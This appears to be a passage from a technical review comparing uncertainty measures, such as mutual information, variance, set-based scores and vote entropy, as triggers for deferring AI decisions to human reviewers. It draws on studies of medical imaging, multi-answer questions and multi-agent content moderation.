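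The trigger that did best with the Bayesian network ranked fifth of ten with dropout, and with the ensemble it did worse than mutual information. Entropy was one of the worst triggers with one network and second best with another. The networks differ in accuracy, so scores can only be compared fairly within a column, but the ranking of the triggers also changes from column to column.

Toure and Stephens blame the approximation behind their score, which becomes unreliable when the predictions are lopsided. By their check, the score was reliable for 63% of grade 3 images with the Bayesian network, 22% with dropout and 85% with the ensemble. The approximation can't be the whole explanation, because the new trigger still performed worse than mutual information with the ensemble.

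They also tested whether epistemic scores respond to label noise. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, in a set of clothing pictures and in CIFAR-10, and measured the percentage change in the epistemic score for each 1% change in the aleatoric score. A result of 0 means the noise did not change the epistemic score, and 1 means both scores changed by the same percentage. This is only a rough test, because noisy labels are less informative and may leave even an exact posterior more uncertain about which hypothesis is true.

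When they trained the whole network as a Bayesian model, the result was at most 0.04 for mutual information and 0.047 for the sum of their scores over all labels, and the sum did slightly better in nine of ten conditions. They then used transfer learning on CIFAR-10, keeping a pretrained image network fixed and training only a Bayesian final part. The result rose to between 0.74 and 1.83 for mutual information and between 0.76 and 1.97 for the sum. Under transfer learning, both "epistemic" scores were therefore largely measuring noise, and the sum lost its small advantage. Many practical systems use transfer learning because training a large network from scratch is expensive.

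### Set-based and distribution-based scores

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of summarising the same ensemble predictions. The distribution-based approach gives every network equal weight. The set-based approach records only the highest and lowest probability that any network gives each label, and treats every distribution within those limits as plausible.

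With two labels, two of the three set-based measures reduce to the width of this range. If one network in five gives the label "left" a probability of 0 and the others give it 1, the width is 1. If only one network in a hundred gives it 0, the width is still 1, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.0099. A set-based trigger is therefore similar to a rule that defers unless all the networks agree.

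Wang and colleagues used three measures for each approach, six types of model and ten training runs. They report 14 benchmarks. Their main results cover eight of these, including four that test abstention. Two of the four use images of lymph-node tissue, one with images from familiar hospitals and the other with images from hospitals that have different scanners. The other two use photographs of ships and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better.

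| Measure | Tissue, familiar hospitals | Tissue, other hospitals | Ships | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.9602 | 0.9637 | 0.9887 | 0.9807 |
| Variance | 0.9625 | 0.9669 | 0.9899 | 0.9815 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9633 | 0.9683 | 0.9904 | 0.9823 |
| Generalized Hartley (set-based) | 0.9633 | 0.9680 | 0.9903 | 0.9822 |
| Maximum mean imprecision (set-based) | 0.9633 | 0.9680 | 0.9901 | 0.9819 |
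| Entropy difference (set-based) | 0.9594 | 0.9613 | 0.9848 | 0.9764 |

The Wasserstein measure is the total distance of the networks' predictions from the single distribution closest to them all. With two labels, that distribution is the median prediction. The generalized Hartley measure reflects how many labels the set leaves open. It requires a calculation for every subset of the labels, so it is practical for ten labels (1,024 subsets) but not for a hundred.

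The best measures of the two kinds differed by at most 0.0003. Mutual information performed worse than variance on all four tasks. The difference was statistically significant for every type of model on three of them, but it was never larger than 0.0032. Wang and colleagues point out that the models were already accurate and that different scores often reject mostly the same inputs.

Mutual information may have done slightly worse because it gives extra weight to disagreement near 0% and 100%, where a model's best guess is usually right. This lowers its accuracy on this test but could help it detect a rare danger. These results also can't show how well set-based scores detect a dissenting hypothesis with little weight. The models used between four and ten predictions each, so a single dissenting prediction had a weight of at least 10%.

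### Scores that look only at the leading answers

In *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026) propose a score based on the two most probable labels. The score is high when the two labels have similar average probabilities or when the networks disagree about them. They argue that disagreement about unlikely labels shouldn't affect whether a person reviews the answer. Zero-one regret works on a similar principle.

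On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, an ensemble of five networks ranked images almost identically by this score and by mutual information, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the correlation fell to 0.77. For a network with 100 separate final layers, it was only 0.59. So the choice between the two scores matters more when there are many labels.

Gillis and colleagues also measured how much of each score's total came from a small share of the images, but this doesn't show which score is the better trigger. If two images have scores of 1 and 3, the second accounts for 75% of the total. Squaring the scores raises its share to 90%, but the model would still defer on the same image first. Neither comparison includes a count of mistakes, so neither shows that the new score leads to better deferrals. Its demonstrated advantage is that it takes less computation.

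### Questions with several right answers

Most tests on language models use questions with one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) used questions with several. They took 468 from a set that Yang, Yoo and Lee built for this purpose in *MAQA*, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They estimated the true probability of each answer from how often it appeared with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the estimates were 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen.

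This let them measure a model's actual error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its prediction from the estimated true distribution, which is its regret under log loss. They then measured how often the higher-scoring of two questions also had the larger error. A random score would be right 50% of the time. They tested three language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions, and calculated mutual information by treating the three as an ensemble. Semantic entropy is the entropy of one model's answers after grouping those that mean the same thing.

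| Score | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |
| Semantic entropy | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |

They also trained small networks to predict the error from the language model's internal activity. On the questions with several answers, these networks were right at most 65% of the time.

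Tomov and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Suppose three models are each certain of a different answer. Their average gives each answer a probability of a third, and mutual information is 1.58 bits. If only one answer is right, the error is also 1.58 bits. More generally, high mutual information requires a spread-out average, which can't give a high probability to a single right answer. But if the question is about the fire triangle and the three answers are heat, fuel and oxygen, the same average is almost exactly right, so the error is less than 0.01 bits even though mutual information is still 1.58 bits.

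The theorem that mutual information equals expected regret under log loss averages over the model's hypotheses, so it assumes that one of them is true. Here the three hypotheses, "always heat", "always fuel" and "always oxygen", are all false, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. It is evidence against treating three language models as draws from a posterior. This is a serious problem in practice because designers rarely have anything better.

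The measure of error is also stricter than many users would want. Judging by mentions in Wikipedia, the answer to "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" should be Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% has an error of about 1.3 bits, even though both answers are correct. If the user only wants one correct name, the model has no reason to defer. The near-random results therefore apply most directly to models that need to report accurate probabilities.

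*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that when a question is unclear and the user has one particular meaning in mind, language models tend to choose one interpretation and answer it confidently. They almost never ask for clarification. Because a model keeps choosing the same interpretation, its repeated answers agree and its uncertainty scores stay low. Some models did better when asked to state their own confidence. When a question had several valid answers, by contrast, uncertainty scores rose even for correct responses.

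Because of these two errors, the model asks about the fire triangle, where it doesn't need help, and acts without asking on an unclear instruction that a human could clarify in a sentence. In the second case, which is closer to the left-exit maze, the score is low because the model has stopped considering the other interpretation.

### When agents disagree about values

Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the same facts. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) studied this in content moderation, where a system decides whether to keep or remove a post. They gave five copies of one language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, different priorities: preventing harm, considering context, following community norms, protecting free expression and applying the law. Each copy made a decision and wrote a justification.

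The test used 1,000 posts from a collection that keeps each human annotator's ratings. The goal was to identify the quarter of posts on which the annotators disagreed most, so that a human could review them. Wawer and Chudziak sorted the posts by whether at least four of the five agents agreed and by how similar the agents' justifications were.

| Decisions | Justifications | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
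|---|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

They suggest that agents who give similar reasons but reach different decisions may be weighing the same considerations differently, which could indicate a conflict of values. A trigger based on these four groups ranked a high-disagreement post above another post 72% of the time. The entropy of the agents' votes, which equals mutual information here because each vote is definite, did so 66% of the time.

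Part of the difference arises because five yes-or-no votes can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so vote entropy has just three possible values. In this test, 762 of the 1,000 posts split 3–2 and therefore had the same score. A vote-entropy trigger would have to send all of them to a human, send none, or choose among them at random, whereas the justifications at least provide a way to rank them.

Wawer and Chudziak do not claim to have detected conflicts of values. People may also disagree because a post lacks context or some annotators were careless, and a model's justification may not reflect how it reached its decision. The advantage over a score based only on differences between justifications also appeared with two other language models, but disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions. This suggests that the signal depends on the priorities the designers chose to include.

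Mutual information is high both when the moderation policy has a definite answer that the agents don't know and when the people who wrote the policy disagree among themselves. In the first case, asking those people can settle the agents' disagreement. In the second, no hypothesis about "what the designers want" is simply true, and one reviewer's decision won't show the model what the others would have chosen.

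### Which results depend on the set-up?

Several of these tests allow a direct comparison of mutual information and variance. The first four rows below cover deferral, and the last three cover using a score to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

| Test | Mutual information | Variance, all labels | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed critical cases, Bayesian network (lower is better) | 0.436 | 0.457 | Mutual information |
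| Missed critical cases, dropout (lower is better) | 0.425 | 0.364 | Variance |
| Accuracy on tissue from other hospitals (higher is better) | 0.9637 | 0.9669 | Variance |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.9807 | 0.9815 | Variance |
| Detecting house numbers (higher is better) | 0.766 | 0.769 | Variance |
| Detecting pictures of clothing (higher is better) | 0.864 | 0.847 | Mutual information |
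| Detecting newborns among intensive-care patients (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.778 | Mutual information |

Neither measure is consistently better. In the retinopathy study, changing how the network approximated its posterior reversed their ranking, even though the images and the definition of risk stayed the same. Wang and colleagues also found that the ranking of measures varied with the model and the dataset, and that the measures differed more in detecting unfamiliar inputs than in deciding when to abstain.

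The advantage of total uncertainty on ordinary error is more stable, and a proof supports it. When the retinopathy models handled 80% of the images, the two total-uncertainty triggers gave the highest accuracy with dropout. With the Bayesian network they ranked first and third, with variance on the critical grades second. Their performance at finding dangerous cases varied enormously between the same two networks, so they are not necessarily the best triggers for that purpose.

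Theoretical and experimental evidence also supports measuring disagreement about the outcome that matters. The benefit follows from the theory of expected regret, and it appeared in the retinopathy study with the two-outcome version of mutual information. However, that version was tested with only one of the three approximations, and no human took over the deferred cases in either that study or the moderation study.
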